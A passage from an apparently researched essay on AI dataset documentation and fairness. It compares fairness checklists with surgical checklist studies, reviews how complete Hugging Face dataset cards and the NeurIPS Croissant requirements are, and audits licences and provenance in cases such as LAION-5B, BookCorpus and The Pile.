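A datasheet is harder to misuse in this way because it doesn't offer a score to aim for, but it can still make people feel safer than they should. One of Boyd's participants was somewhat reassured that the dataset had a datasheet at all, since this suggested that someone had already aired the concerns about using it. That participant still read it critically and spent over nine minutes working through the ethical problems, longer than anyone else, but a busier reader might have felt reassured and looked no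 further.

### What happened when hospitals adopted checklists

None of these researchers tested a fairness checklist or followed a product through to its effects on people. In surgery, one of the models for fairness checklists, researchers have run large studies of patient outcomes after hospitals introduce a checklist.

The most famous result comes from *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, by Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009). They introduced a World Health Organization checklist at eight hospitals, in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. Surgical teams confirmed its 19 items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. Teams checked, for instance, that a patient who needed antibiotics had received them within the past hour, and that the team had counted all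 the sponges. Everyone in the room also introduced themselves by name and role.

The researchers tracked 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Many hospitals around the world then adopted the checklist.

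Ontario's government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, starting in July 2010. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used this as a natural experiment. They asked hospitals when they had introduced their checklists, and had enough data to analyse 101 hospitals. For each hospital, they compared operations during three months well before the checklist was introduced (109,341 operations across all hospitals) with those during three months well after (106,370).

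Deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, after adjustment for differences such as patients' age and type of operation. Complications barely changed, at 3.86% before and 3.82% after. No hospital had a statistically significant change in deaths.

| Patients | Deaths before | Deaths after | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight hospitals in the 2009 study | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
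| The four in high-income countries | 0.9% | 0.6% | 18% |
| The four in low- or middle-income countries | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| All 101 Ontario hospitals | 0.71% | 0.65% | 7% or 13%, depending on the statistical model |
| Ontario patients admitted to hospital | 1.71% | 1.58% | 11% |

The Ontario result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, though it is often summarised as showing that the checklist failed. The data fit anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. If the fall in deaths was real and the checklist caused it, the checklist prevented about 64 deaths in three months, a large benefit from one page of questions. The study does make it very unlikely that checklists came close to halving deaths in Ontario, as they seemed to do in 2009.

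### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the explanation is probably that Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. Around 61% of the operations there were on outpatients, who seldom die. The 2009 study also had its clearest results in poorer countries. Deaths fell at its four hospitals in high-income countries after the checklist was introduced, but the study had too few patients there to rule out chance. Lower risk can't be the whole explanation, though, because complications fell significantly at those four hospitals, from 10.3% to 7.1%. In Ontario, Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths even among emergency patients, over 4% of whom died.

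The hospitals also introduced their checklists differently. In the 2009 study, each hospital had a local researcher in charge and the support of its management. Haynes and colleagues told the local teams where their existing practice fell short, sent them a training video and visited every site. Almost all the Ontario hospitals also used some educational programme, but they had a different reason to take part, which was a government requirement. According to Urbach and colleagues, the only other studies with effects as large as those of 2009 had included team training or a wider safety system with several checklists. Patient Safety Solutions' newsletter, *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, describes a related debate about whether the checklist itself or the change in culture that came with it saved lives in 2009.

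Hospitals that adopted a checklist early did no better than others, which may suggest that willingness is not decisive. But early adoption is only a rough sign of enthusiasm, and it is little evidence of what happened in the operating room.

Surgical teams in Ontario may also have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Nearly all the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Leape, a Harvard public health researcher, wrote an editorial to accompany the study, and The Hospitalist summarized his remarks under the heading *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. The 2009 study gives some reason for suspicion. Its researchers recorded whether each patient received six basic safety measures, and only 56.7% received all six with the checklist in place, up from 34.2% before. This figure doesn't measure how often teams used the checklist, but it shows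 that hospitals that are trying hard can still miss many basic steps.

A simpler possibility is that the 2009 study overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group of hospitals without a checklist, so any other improvement that year would have looked like an effect of the checklist. The Ontario study had no such group either, but its hospitals started using checklists at different times and it covered almost 30 times as many operations. Its estimate is therefore the better guide to what happens when a whole health system adopts a checklist, and the 2009 result is closer to what committed hospitals can achieve with help.

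The most relevant part of this history for AI companies is Ontario's public reporting of compliance, which resembled the quarterly list of product managers that a practitioner had proposed to Madaio and colleagues. Hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance, but deaths hardly changed. A company that tracks completed checklists should expect high completion rates, and would need another measure to learn whether its products had become fairer.

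### Where the comparison with AI fails

Fairness has no agreed steps like those on a surgical checklist, and its questions take much longer to answer. A surgical team can check in seconds whether the patient has had antibiotics, but working out who would lose power because of an AI system could take weeks. A Harvard School of Public Health press release about the 2009 study, *hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications*, included the advice that medical checklists must be "short, extremely simple, and carefully tested in the real world". The Microsoft checklist met none of these conditions at publication. That may be unavoidable given the subject, but it is a reason not to assume that a fairness checklist would work as well as a surgical one, even under ideal conditions.

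Surgery is also much easier to study. Ontario's hospitals perform over 100,000 operations in three months and record which patients died. Even so, a simple comparison would have needed nearly 300,000 operations in each period to reliably detect a fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65%. A company launches far fewer products, and each is different. If one of them treats some people badly, the harm may appear months later as a refused loan or a missed diagnosis, and there may be no record connecting it to the product. AI researchers could avoid some of these problems by counting errors for each group instead of final harms, since one product can make millions of decisions. But those decisions all come from the same system, so a sound test of a checklist would still have to compare many teams.

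The people using the two kinds of checklist also have different interests. Surgeons may resent the delay, but the check takes only a minute or two, and everyone in the operating room wants the patient to avoid infection. A product team that answers a fairness checklist honestly may have to delay its launch to protect people who may never learn that the product could have harmed them.

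## What published dataset documentation contains

Outside an experiment like Boyd's, people choosing a dataset usually have to rely on the documentation its creators published. These documents are public, so researchers have been able to count thousands of them.

### Dataset cards on Hugging Face in 2023

Hugging Face gives creators a template for the dataset card that accompanies their data. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on the platform on 16 March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a card file, but 6,578 of the files were empty, so 7,433 datasets (30.9%) had a card with any content.

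Few people used the undocumented datasets. Datasets with a non-empty card accounted for 95.0% of all downloads, and 82 datasets accounted for 80%. Many of the undocumented datasets were probably tests or personal projects that nobody expected others to use.

The template has five sections: a description of the dataset, its structure, how the creators made it, "considerations for using the data", and additional information such as the licence. The considerations section covers social impact, biases and other limitations. Yang and colleagues used software to check whether there was anything under each section heading. By this measure, 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had all five sections completed, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads.

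In the top 100 cards, 36.2% of the text was in the description section and 33.6% was about structure, such as file formats and column names. Only 2.1% was in the considerations section. When creators wrote this section, it averaged 98.2 words, enough to be useful. For example, the creators of one speech dataset warned that women made up less than half of the speakers in most of its languages.

Five doctoral students then rated 150 of the cards from 0 to 5. The best-rated aspect, the description of the dataset, averaged only 2.92. Guidance on how to use the data averaged 1.14.

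Good cards might attract users, but having many users also gives creators more reason to improve their cards, and a well-funded organisation has the money to produce both a popular dataset and a careful description. To try to isolate the effect of usage instructions, Yang and colleagues trained a language model to predict a dataset's download rank from its card, then deleted the instructions from 567 cards. The predicted rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.0185. Because this result describes only the model's predictions, they suggest a randomised trial to find out how people respond. But downloads would be a poor measure of whether cards promote fairness, because a card that warns people away from an unsuitable dataset should reduce its downloads.

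### A share of text mistaken for a completion rate

The figures from this study are easy to confuse because some are rates of completion and one is a share of text.

| Figure | What it measures | Which cards |
|---|---|---|
| 86.0% | Cards with all five sections completed | The 100 most downloaded datasets |
| 7.9% | Cards with all five sections completed | Datasets with no downloads |
| 2.1% | Share of the text that is in the considerations section | The 100 most downloaded datasets |
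| 8% | Cards with the considerations section completed | Hugging Face cards in general |

Arda and colleagues, for example, cite the study as showing that creators complete the responsible-AI sections of Hugging Face cards less than 2% of the time. The mistake began in the study's discussion, where Yang and colleagues write that about 2% of cards contain the considerations section. A table in their appendix gives 8% for Hugging Face and 2% for GitHub, a code-sharing site where they tried their method on a separate set of datasets.

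Some of the study's other figures are also inconsistent. If the considerations section is complete in 8% of cards, at most 8% can have all five sections complete, but another table puts overall "adherence to guidelines" at 29%. The study also describes completion of the considerations section as consistently low, even for popular datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the 86.0%. The most likely explanation is that the measures use different definitions of a completed section, so the 86.0% figure is weak evidence that creators of popular datasets wrote anything substantial about bias.

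### What closer reading found

An older study supports that suspicion. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, looked for 39 kinds of information about 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four platforms. The study appeared at a conference in 2023, though the online version dates from 2025. The researchers read only the page where people download the data, since that is what a typical user sees. Only three of the 25 Hugging Face datasets had any information about biases or offensive content, and none of the datasets from the other platforms did.

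Creators described past uses of their data on 95 of the 100 pages but listed uses to avoid on only two. Thirty-eight of the datasets were about people, and only two of those had information on whether the people had consented. None of the 100 pages had an analysis of how the dataset might affect the people in it.

Every dataset on OpenML and the UC Irvine repository had a description of its licence, because both platforms had a field for it, compared with 48% of datasets on Hugging Face. Platforms can apparently get creators to state a licence by adding a field, although the stated licence can be wrong. A field may not be enough for questions about bias, which are harder to answer and already had a place in Hugging Face's template.

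Counting completed fields also doesn't show whether dataset creators explained their choices. In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (2024), Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues developed a scoring guide to assess this and applied it to 25 datasets from NeurIPS, the machine learning conference. They based the guide on data curation, the work that archivists and librarians do to keep data usable for others. Curators follow a written policy that explains how they decide what to keep and what to discard. Machine learning researchers often try to collect as much data as possible, and may treat the size of a dataset as an achievement in itself.

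Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that machine learning researchers struggle to apply standard curation principles. The team also had trouble scoring the documentation, because machine learning and data curation use some of the same terms with different meanings, the scoring guide left room for interpretation, and it was unclear how much documentation a dataset's creators should be responsible for. A low score could therefore reflect either careless documentation or a different view of what creators should document.

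Datasets may be impossible to compare even when their documentation is thorough. In *Right the Docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) interviewed 13 practitioners who worked with voice or similar data and analysed the documents for nine voice datasets, including Mozilla Common Voice. Speech recognition requires recordings of many different speakers, while voice synthesis requires many recordings of the same person. Engineers choosing a dataset for either purpose need to know who is speaking and in what conditions, but Reid and Williams found this information scattered and recorded in incompatible ways. One practitioner, who wanted a balance of men and women, described having to "dig deeply into the corpus" for details that were sometimes missing.

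### Newer counts of cards and papers

The data in all of these studies is now several years old, but cards collected in August 2025 show much the same pattern. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,481 of these cards, for datasets used in generative AI. Creators usually described the data's structure and collection well but wrote much less about privacy, legal and ethical matters, and limitations, whether the data was text, images, audio or a mix.

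Zhang and colleagues included only datasets linked to a scientific paper, so the average card on the platform is probably worse than those in their sample. They also measured completeness rather indirectly. An AI model sorted each card's contents into fields and rated its own confidence in each, and these ratings determined the score. Downloads were only weakly related to completeness, with a rank correlation of 0.26 (1 would mean identical rankings).

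Research papers contain more about bias than cards do. Arda and colleagues built a test of automatic documentation by collecting 602 papers about datasets, mostly popular ones, and recording which of Croissant's fields each paper covered. An AI model drafted every record, and people then checked the drafts for 102 of the papers.

| Information | 102 papers checked by people | 500 papers with no human check |
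|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 100% | 100% |
| Limitations | 95% | 90% |
| Known biases | 74% | 49% |
| Social impact | 66% | 42% |
| Who labelled the data (demographics) | 43% | 30% |
| Personal or sensitive information | 30% | 26% |
| When the data was collected | 26% | 21% |
| Licence | 24% | 19% |

The 500 papers are probably more typical, because the researchers chose the other 102 by hand. But AI models tend to fill in fields that a paper doesn't cover, so the true rates for the 500 may be lower still.

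The high figure for limitations also needs some caution, because authors who write that their dataset is small have described a limitation even if they never considered who is missing from it. The low figure for licences is less worrying, since creators often give the licence on the download page. A consumer may need to read the card for the licence and the paper for the biases, and can easily miss one or the other.

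Dataset documentation helps people who use a finished model only if they know which datasets went into it. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examines about 98,000 AI bills of materials, machine-readable inventories of what a model is made from. Software generated them from information about models on Hugging Face. Only 39.35% had any information about datasets. The share was 64.93% for models that referred to a paper and 35.35% for the rest.

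The largest companies often don't identify their datasets either. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major AI developers on how much they disclose about their models, including the training data. The average score was about 40 out of 100 in the 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The researchers changed some of the criteria and added new companies in 2025, so the lower average doesn't necessarily mean that the same companies disclosed less.

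These counts cover public documents, and a company's internal records may be very different. A team might keep detailed notes on a dataset and publish nothing, for competitive or legal reasons, unless a law requires a summary. Another might write a polished card for the one dataset it releases and keep no records for the rest. A search of Hugging Face wouldn't find the scattered internal notes that Heger and colleagues describe. The counts measure what outsiders can learn, which is what matters to a researcher at another institution or to someone badly affected by the system, but they don't measure how often practitioners document data inside companies.

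### What NeurIPS now requires

The strongest new pressure on dataset creators is a NeurIPS rule that requires authors to fill in Croissant's responsible-AI fields. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues announced it in May 2026 in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*. Authors already had to submit a Croissant file, but hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and Kaggle could generate most of it. The platforms don't fill in the new fields, so authors have to do it themselves.

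The NeurIPS guidelines require authors to describe the dataset's limitations, biases, intended uses and social impact, and any personal or sensitive information it contains. They must also list the older datasets it came from, state whether it includes synthetic data, and explain how they collected, labelled and cleaned the data. Under limitations, they must name any uses they advise against. Rondina and colleagues found such advice for only two of their 100 datasets. Under biases, authors should consider which groups the data may over- or under-represent.

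Many practitioners have told interviewers that nobody rewards them for documentation. NeurIPS authors have a clear incentive, because leaving out the responsible-AI fields may be grounds for rejecting their paper. A NeurIPS publication can matter a great deal to a researcher's career, so most authors will probably write something in those fields.

It is less certain that authors write anything useful. Reviewers check that the information is present, and authors can use the fields to point to a section of the paper. NeurIPS does try to encourage some thought. In its *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for filling in the missing fields, it asks authors to document which tasks their dataset wasn't designed for and when they expect it to fail. Authors could still answer with one vague sentence, perhaps written by an AI model.

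Arda and colleagues drafted their records in January 2026, before the announcement, so their counts can't show the rule's effect. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 submissions could show whether authors wrote more, and human reviewers could judge whether the answers were specific to each dataset. The rule doesn't cover the many datasets that people upload without submitting a paper to this part of the conference.

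### How software fills in the fields

The best system that Arda and colleagues tested converts a paper to plain text, removes the reference list, and gives the rest to an AI model with a definition of each of Croissant's 30 fields. The model is instructed to use only information in the paper and to leave a field empty if the paper doesn't cover it. It returns all 30 answers at once, and a program checks their format.

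More elaborate systems, which divided the work into several steps or among several calls to a model, did worse. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, they missed 10.9% to 14.8% of the responsible-AI information in the papers, compared with 2.4% for the simple system. This was partly because authors scatter the information. A paper might mention the labellers' backgrounds in one section and a resulting bias in another, and some of the elaborate systems read only selected passages or put an answer in the wrong field.

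The top score of 0.71 includes partial credit for partly correct answers, so it isn't the share of answers that were right. Invented or missing answers earned no credit, and fields that the model correctly left empty didn't count. For the responsible-AI fields alone, the score was 0.69. Another AI model graded those longer answers, and it agreed with human graders in 71.5% of 200 cases weighted towards difficult ones. When the two disagreed, the AI grader was usually more generous, so the scores may be slightly too high.

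Of the faults human checkers found in the drafts, 43.0% were incomplete answers, 19.5% were answers in the wrong field, and 9.7% were invented answers. Invented answers can do more damage than the other two, especially in the fields on bias and social impact. If a model infers a likely bias and records it as though the dataset's creators had reported it, a reader will assume that someone looked at the data.

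Zhang and colleagues' system carries this risk by design. It first searches the paper and the dataset's page, rewording its question up to ten times for each field. If a field is still empty, it finds up to ten cards for similar datasets and writes an answer based on theirs. It can fill in limitations and ethical considerations this way, but never facts such as the creators' names.

If several speech datasets have cards with a warning that they contain few older speakers, the system could add the same warning to the card for a new speech dataset whose creators never asked anyone's age. The warning would be a guess based on other people's data, though it may well be true and may even prompt a useful check. Zhang and colleagues mark borrowed text in their examples, and without that mark a reader couldn't tell such a guess from a warning based on the dataset itself. The system in effect automates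 the copying of finished cards that Pushkarna and colleagues saw at Google.

Zhang and colleagues write that their system's data cards surpass human ones, but only the AI judges rated them higher. On a scale from 1 to 5, the two AI judges gave the generated cards averages of 4.47 and 4.48, and both gave the human versions 4.31. Two groups of master's students rated 50 data cards and preferred the human versions, by 3.59 to 3.34 and by 3.70 to 2.74. Other students had prepared those human versions with the help of AI drafts, so the study did not compare the system's cards with cards written by a dataset's own creators.

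### Whether checking a draft is enough

Gebru and colleagues feared that automation would remove the reflection that datasheets were meant to prompt. The templates in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021), which include Hugging Face's, use free text partly for the same reason. But the paper also contains a good argument for automation, which is that documentation standards can make publishing harder for inexperienced or poorly funded researchers. Doctoral students, for example, may have to fill in a long template just before a deadline because they can't pay someone else to do it, as a large company can.

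Automation doesn't remove all of that work, since someone at least has to check what the software wrote. In *From Reflection to Repair*, Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 publications on dataset documentation and concluded that even tools designed to save effort impose work on individuals and don't account for the support that organisations would need to provide.

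Arda and colleagues propose that software draft the record and the dataset's authors review it, paying most attention to the fields where models do worst. This would save a lot of typing, but it would preserve reflection only if authors thought about the questions as carefully when editing a draft as when filling in an empty box.

A test that Arda and colleagues ran for another purpose gives some reason for doubt. Their human checkers had started from drafts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. To see whether this had affected the final records, they had people check ten of the papers again, starting from drafts by GPT-5.4. Each model scored higher against the records that began as its own drafts. GPT-5.4 scored 0.673 against the first set of records and 0.930 against the second, while Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.824 and 0.634.

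The papers hadn't changed, so the difference came largely from the drafts. Although at least three people had rated each answer, the results still depended heavily on which model had gone first. The scores of most other models barely changed, so this doesn't undermine the ranking. But it suggests that reviewers tend to accept a plausible draft, even where they might have written something different.

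A dataset's authors know more than these checkers did and would catch some mistakes that outsiders can't. They may also be busier and more inclined to accept a flattering summary. A reasonable compromise would be to have software fill in facts such as file formats and dates, but have authors answer questions about bias, consent and unsuitable uses before they see a draft. The software could then list anything in the paper that their answers left out.

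### LAION-5B, a documented dataset with links to abuse images

A dataset can have a datasheet and still contain things its creators never found. In 2022, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to web images, each with a caption. LAION took the links and captions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used software to keep only those where the image matched the caption. Developers trained image generators, including Stable Diffusion, on parts of the collection.

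LAION's researchers included a datasheet with the paper that introduced the dataset. They warned that the links came from the web without human curation and could lead to disturbing images. They provided automatic scores to help users filter out pornography, and they advised against using the dataset for finished commercial products.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries suspected of linking to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. Thiel relied mainly on digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which let software recognise an image without anyone looking at it.

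LAION's researchers could have listed these links in the datasheet only if they had known about them, and ordinary inspection would almost certainly have missed them. Fewer than one in a million entries were suspected, so someone who looked at 100,000 random images would have had about a 5% chance of seeing at least one. Deliberately searching for such images is also illegal in many countries, and only certain organisations have access to the fingerprints.

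The researchers could have reported which checks they had not done, and LAION could have asked a child-protection organisation to run a check before the release. They had some warning, because in 2021 Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe had found pornography and images of rape in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor. A general statement that a dataset may contain disturbing material is true of almost any dataset collected from the web, so it gives readers little reason to investigate. From a specific statement, such as "We have not compared these links with lists of known abuse images", readers would have learned which check still needed to be done.

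LAION withdrew the dataset when the findings came out. It then worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Stanford, and in August 2024 released Re-LAION-5B, a new version with 2,236 suspect links removed. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues observe that published datasets are difficult or impossible to retract. LAION could ask people to delete their copies of the original, but it could not make them do so or change the models they had already trained.

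## Tracing datasets to their sources and licences

When a dataset turns out to contain something it shouldn't, as LAION-5B did, people who have built on it may not know they are affected. Researchers have spent several years tracing the sources of popular datasets and found that the datasets are often listed with the wrong licence or none.

### What a provenance record contains

A full provenance record includes a dataset's origins, terms, changes, date and parent datasets (the older datasets that went into it). For a language model, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends recording which version of each dataset was used in training. Some writers call the history of changes "lineage". *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) distinguishes lineage from provenance, while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as part of provenance.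 The broader definition is more useful for fairness because a filter applied partway through processing can remove most of the text in a dialect.

In an invented example, a university team records 10,000 clips of people speaking Nigerian English and releases them for non-commercial use. A developer merges them with two other speech datasets, which together have 90,000 clips and allow commercial use. The developer's merging program has an MIT licence, which permits almost any use, so the developer labels the whole collection MIT too.

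| Part of the record | What the university wrote | What the collection's page shows |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Interviews in Lagos and Kano | "Public speech datasets" |
| Creator | The university team | The developer |
| Date | 2021 | 2024 |
| Licence | Non-commercial use only | MIT |
| Consent | Speakers agreed to academic research | Nothing |
| Changes | Removed speakers' names | Cut clips to ten seconds |
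| Parent datasets | None | Nothing |

A company that wants to build a voice assistant finds the collection, sees the MIT label and starts training on it. The company is then using the speakers' voices in a way they didn't agree to, even if nobody lied to the company.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how an auditor can recover the missing information. The initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, designed the procedure with legal experts. The auditor first gathers every licence reported for the dataset on sharing platforms, in its code repository and in the paper about it. The auditor then looks for a licence that the creators gave to the data itself. In the example, the auditor would find that the MIT licence applied to the program, then trace the three parent datasets and look up their licences.

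The auditor classifies each licence by whether it limits commercial use, whether users must credit the creators, and whether anything made from the data must carry the same licence. If a dataset has several licences, the strictest condition applies. The auditor also notes who made the dataset, where its contents came from and how widely people use it, because a company's lawyers may also want to consider these.

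The company now knows it can't sell a product trained on the whole collection without breaching the university's terms. It could delete the university's clips and keep the other 90,000. But if only 2,000 of those contain Nigerian English, its share would fall from 12% of the clips (12,000 of 100,000) to about 2% (2,000 of 90,000), and the assistant would probably understand Nigerian speakers less well. It would be better to ask the university and the speakers for permission, which the company can do only because the auditor has identified them.

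### Missing and wrong licences

Mahari and colleagues applied this procedure to 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections, mostly used to teach language models to follow instructions. GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to their data, listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. After tracing them, the auditors still found no licence for about 31%.

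The auditors also report that the platforms' labels were too permissive for 29% of the datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. These counts include many cases where the platform showed no licence at all, so they don't show how often the platforms offered restricted data for commercial use. The auditors classed 432 of the datasets as non-commercial or academic-only, and the platforms labelled those as follows.

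| Platform | Licence allowing commercial use | No licence | Non-commercial or academic licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 58 | 374 | 0 |
| Hugging Face | 122 | 217 | 93 |
| Papers with Code | 7 | 256 | 169 |

Hugging Face overstated what users were permitted to do with 28% of the restricted datasets, but missing licences were the more common problem on all three platforms. The number of restricted datasets is debatable. The auditors counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence because the terms forbid using its models' output to build competing models, but they may not bind someone who only downloads a dataset that another person generated.

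Experts also disagree about what a missing licence means. Mahari and colleagues argue that developers can often treat such data as available for commercial use, depending on the country and how much risk they will accept. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Don't Trust the Label* that the rights holder keeps full copyright by default. This uncertainty tends to give an advantage to companies willing to risk using the data, since more cautious companies will avoid it.

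A dataset's licence may also conflict with the terms of the websites or AI models its contents came from. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, traced 3,916 datasets to their sources. Only 25% of the text datasets, 33% of the speech datasets and 32% of the video datasets had non-commercial licences, but source restrictions affected 99.8% of the text, 78% of the hours of speech and 99% of the hours of video. For text, the cause was often a clause like OpenAI's, which forbids using its models' output to develop competing models. Much of the speech and video came from YouTube, whose terms forbid outsiders from crawling it.

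These percentages are so high partly because a dataset counts as restricted if even one of its sources is. Longpre and colleagues leave open whether such terms are enforceable, but a developer who reads only the dataset's licence would not know that the question exists.

Newer audits trace licences further, into finished software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects, and found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application dropped restrictive terms. *Don't Trust the Label*, by the same team, followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Permissive licences were kept throughout the chain in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.7% for share-alike licences, which require anything derived from the data to carry the same terms. One popular model has a permissive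 label even though three of its 21 declared training datasets have share-alike terms and nine have no declared licence.

A dataset with a correct permissive label may still lack the licence text that users are supposed to pass on. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that the full text was missing from 96.5% of the permissively labelled datasets they examined. When a dataset did have a proper copyright notice, only 27.59% of models included it.

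These audits examine licence labels, and a changed label isn't always a breach of the law. Developers who train a model on copyrighted data often rely on fair use, a US exception to copyright that courts apply case by case. The sample is also unusual, since only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets. *Don't Trust the Label* reports that a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a licence was trained on a dataset without one. Correcting the records of a few widely used datasets would therefore help many developers.

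### Websites that withdraw permission

A dataset's licence describes what its creators allow, but the owners of the websites the data came from may want something else. Website owners can state their wishes in their terms of service or in a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a site that crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may visit. Crawlers can ignore the file, although the major search engines follow it.

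In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) used archived copies of about 14,000 web domains to see how each site's rules had changed between January 2016 and April 2024. The domains were sources for C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three large text collections used to train language models. Nearly 4,000 were among the largest sources, and the other 10,000 were chosen at random.

In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three collections came from sites that completely blocked at least one major AI developer or web archive. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from less than 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. It rose most among news sites, from 3% to nearly 45% in a year.

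Terms of service were stricter than robots.txt. Longpre and colleagues estimate that these terms restrict crawling or AI use for about 45% of C4, but this figure is much less certain than the robots.txt figures. A separate estimate in the paper is 43%, plus or minus 15 percentage points, and the margin for RefinedWeb is 30 points.

A robots.txt file is also a poor record of consent. Among C4's largest sources, sites blocking OpenAI accounted for 25.9% of the text and sites blocking Meta for only 4.1%. Some owners may prefer Meta, but many have probably never heard of its crawler. About 4.5% of sites tried to block Anthropic using names that the company says don't belong to its crawlers. The file reflects only the wishes of whoever runs the site. Forum members and the people in a newspaper's photographs have no say in it.

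Permission can change after data is collected. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) studied CommonPool, a set of images and captions from the Common Crawl archive. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, yet about 353,000 of the sites examined named its crawler in that file, probably because many owners had added it after the archive copied their pages. A provenance record needs the date of the crawl and a copy of the site's rules on that date to show whether the site allowed collection at the time.

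More recent evidence suggests that some blocks work. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites research showing that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt. But *terms.txt* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare documented the AI search company Perplexity using undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its declared crawler.

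If developers respect these blocks, Longpre and colleagues expect the developers' data to contain less news, fewer forum discussions, and more pages from shops and organisations. The study's data ends in April 2024, so it can't show how far this change has gone. Respecting people's wishes about their own work is a good reason to accept some loss of variety, but a developer should check whose writing has disappeared.

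### BookCorpus, documented six years late

In 2015, researchers in Toronto and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published BookCorpus, a collection of 11,038 free books from Smashwords, a site for self-published e-books. They made it for a system that matched books with films, and described it in a short paragraph and six summary statistics. Google later used it to train BERT, an influential language model, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models.

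In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus, which had none. The dataset's creators no longer offered it, but Bandy and Vincent obtained the files through a security flaw on the creators' website and reported the flaw. The 11,038 files contained only 7,185 distinct books, six of which appeared five times each. Romance made up 26.1% of the files, compared with 16.0% of the books listed on Smashwords in 2021.

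Many of the books also contained notices forbidding anyone to redistribute them, even for free. The authors had chosen to give their books to readers, but nobody had asked them about training AI. One told *The Guardian*, "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book". At least 406 of the books were no longer free, but their authors had no way to remove the free copies from the dataset.

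Bandy and Vincent learned a surprising amount without the creators' help, mostly by counting files and searching for phrases. They couldn't establish who collected the books, exactly when, or how the text was cleaned, and they found nothing in the dataset that identified the book authors' demographics. A creator could have answered these questions in a few minutes in 2015.

More than 30 language models had used BookCorpus by the time its datasheet appeared. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues found 1,695 applications that still depended on models trained on the dataset. This shows how long an undocumented dataset can stay in use. It doesn't show that developers read the datasheet's warnings and ignored them, because some of those models are older than the datasheet.

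### The Pile, and what happened after it named its source

The research group EleutherAI was far more open about The Pile, an 825-gibibyte collection of text from 22 sources that it released in January 2021. *The Pile* (2021), the paper that introduced it, explains that the group wrote a datasheet partly because practitioners seemed to use datasheets more than the alternatives.

Biderman, Bicheno and Gao published *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) a year after the dataset. They state that one component, Books3, came from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. They count 196,640 books in Books3 and say that it is "almost entirely comprised of copyrighted works". They argue that using them was fair use under US law, and tell readers how to leave out any component they are worried about. They answer "No" to the question of whether anyone had notified the people whose data they had collected.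 The Pile itself has an MIT licence.

Some readers seem to have understood the risk. Rappler reports that authors suing Meta cited 2021 chat messages by Tim Dettmers, a researcher then working with the company. He wrote that many people at Facebook wanted to use The Pile but that "we are unable to use it for legal reasons". Meta nevertheless listed Books3 among the training data for its first Llama model in February 2023. If the authors' reading of the messages is right, Meta used the books even though people there knew about the problem.

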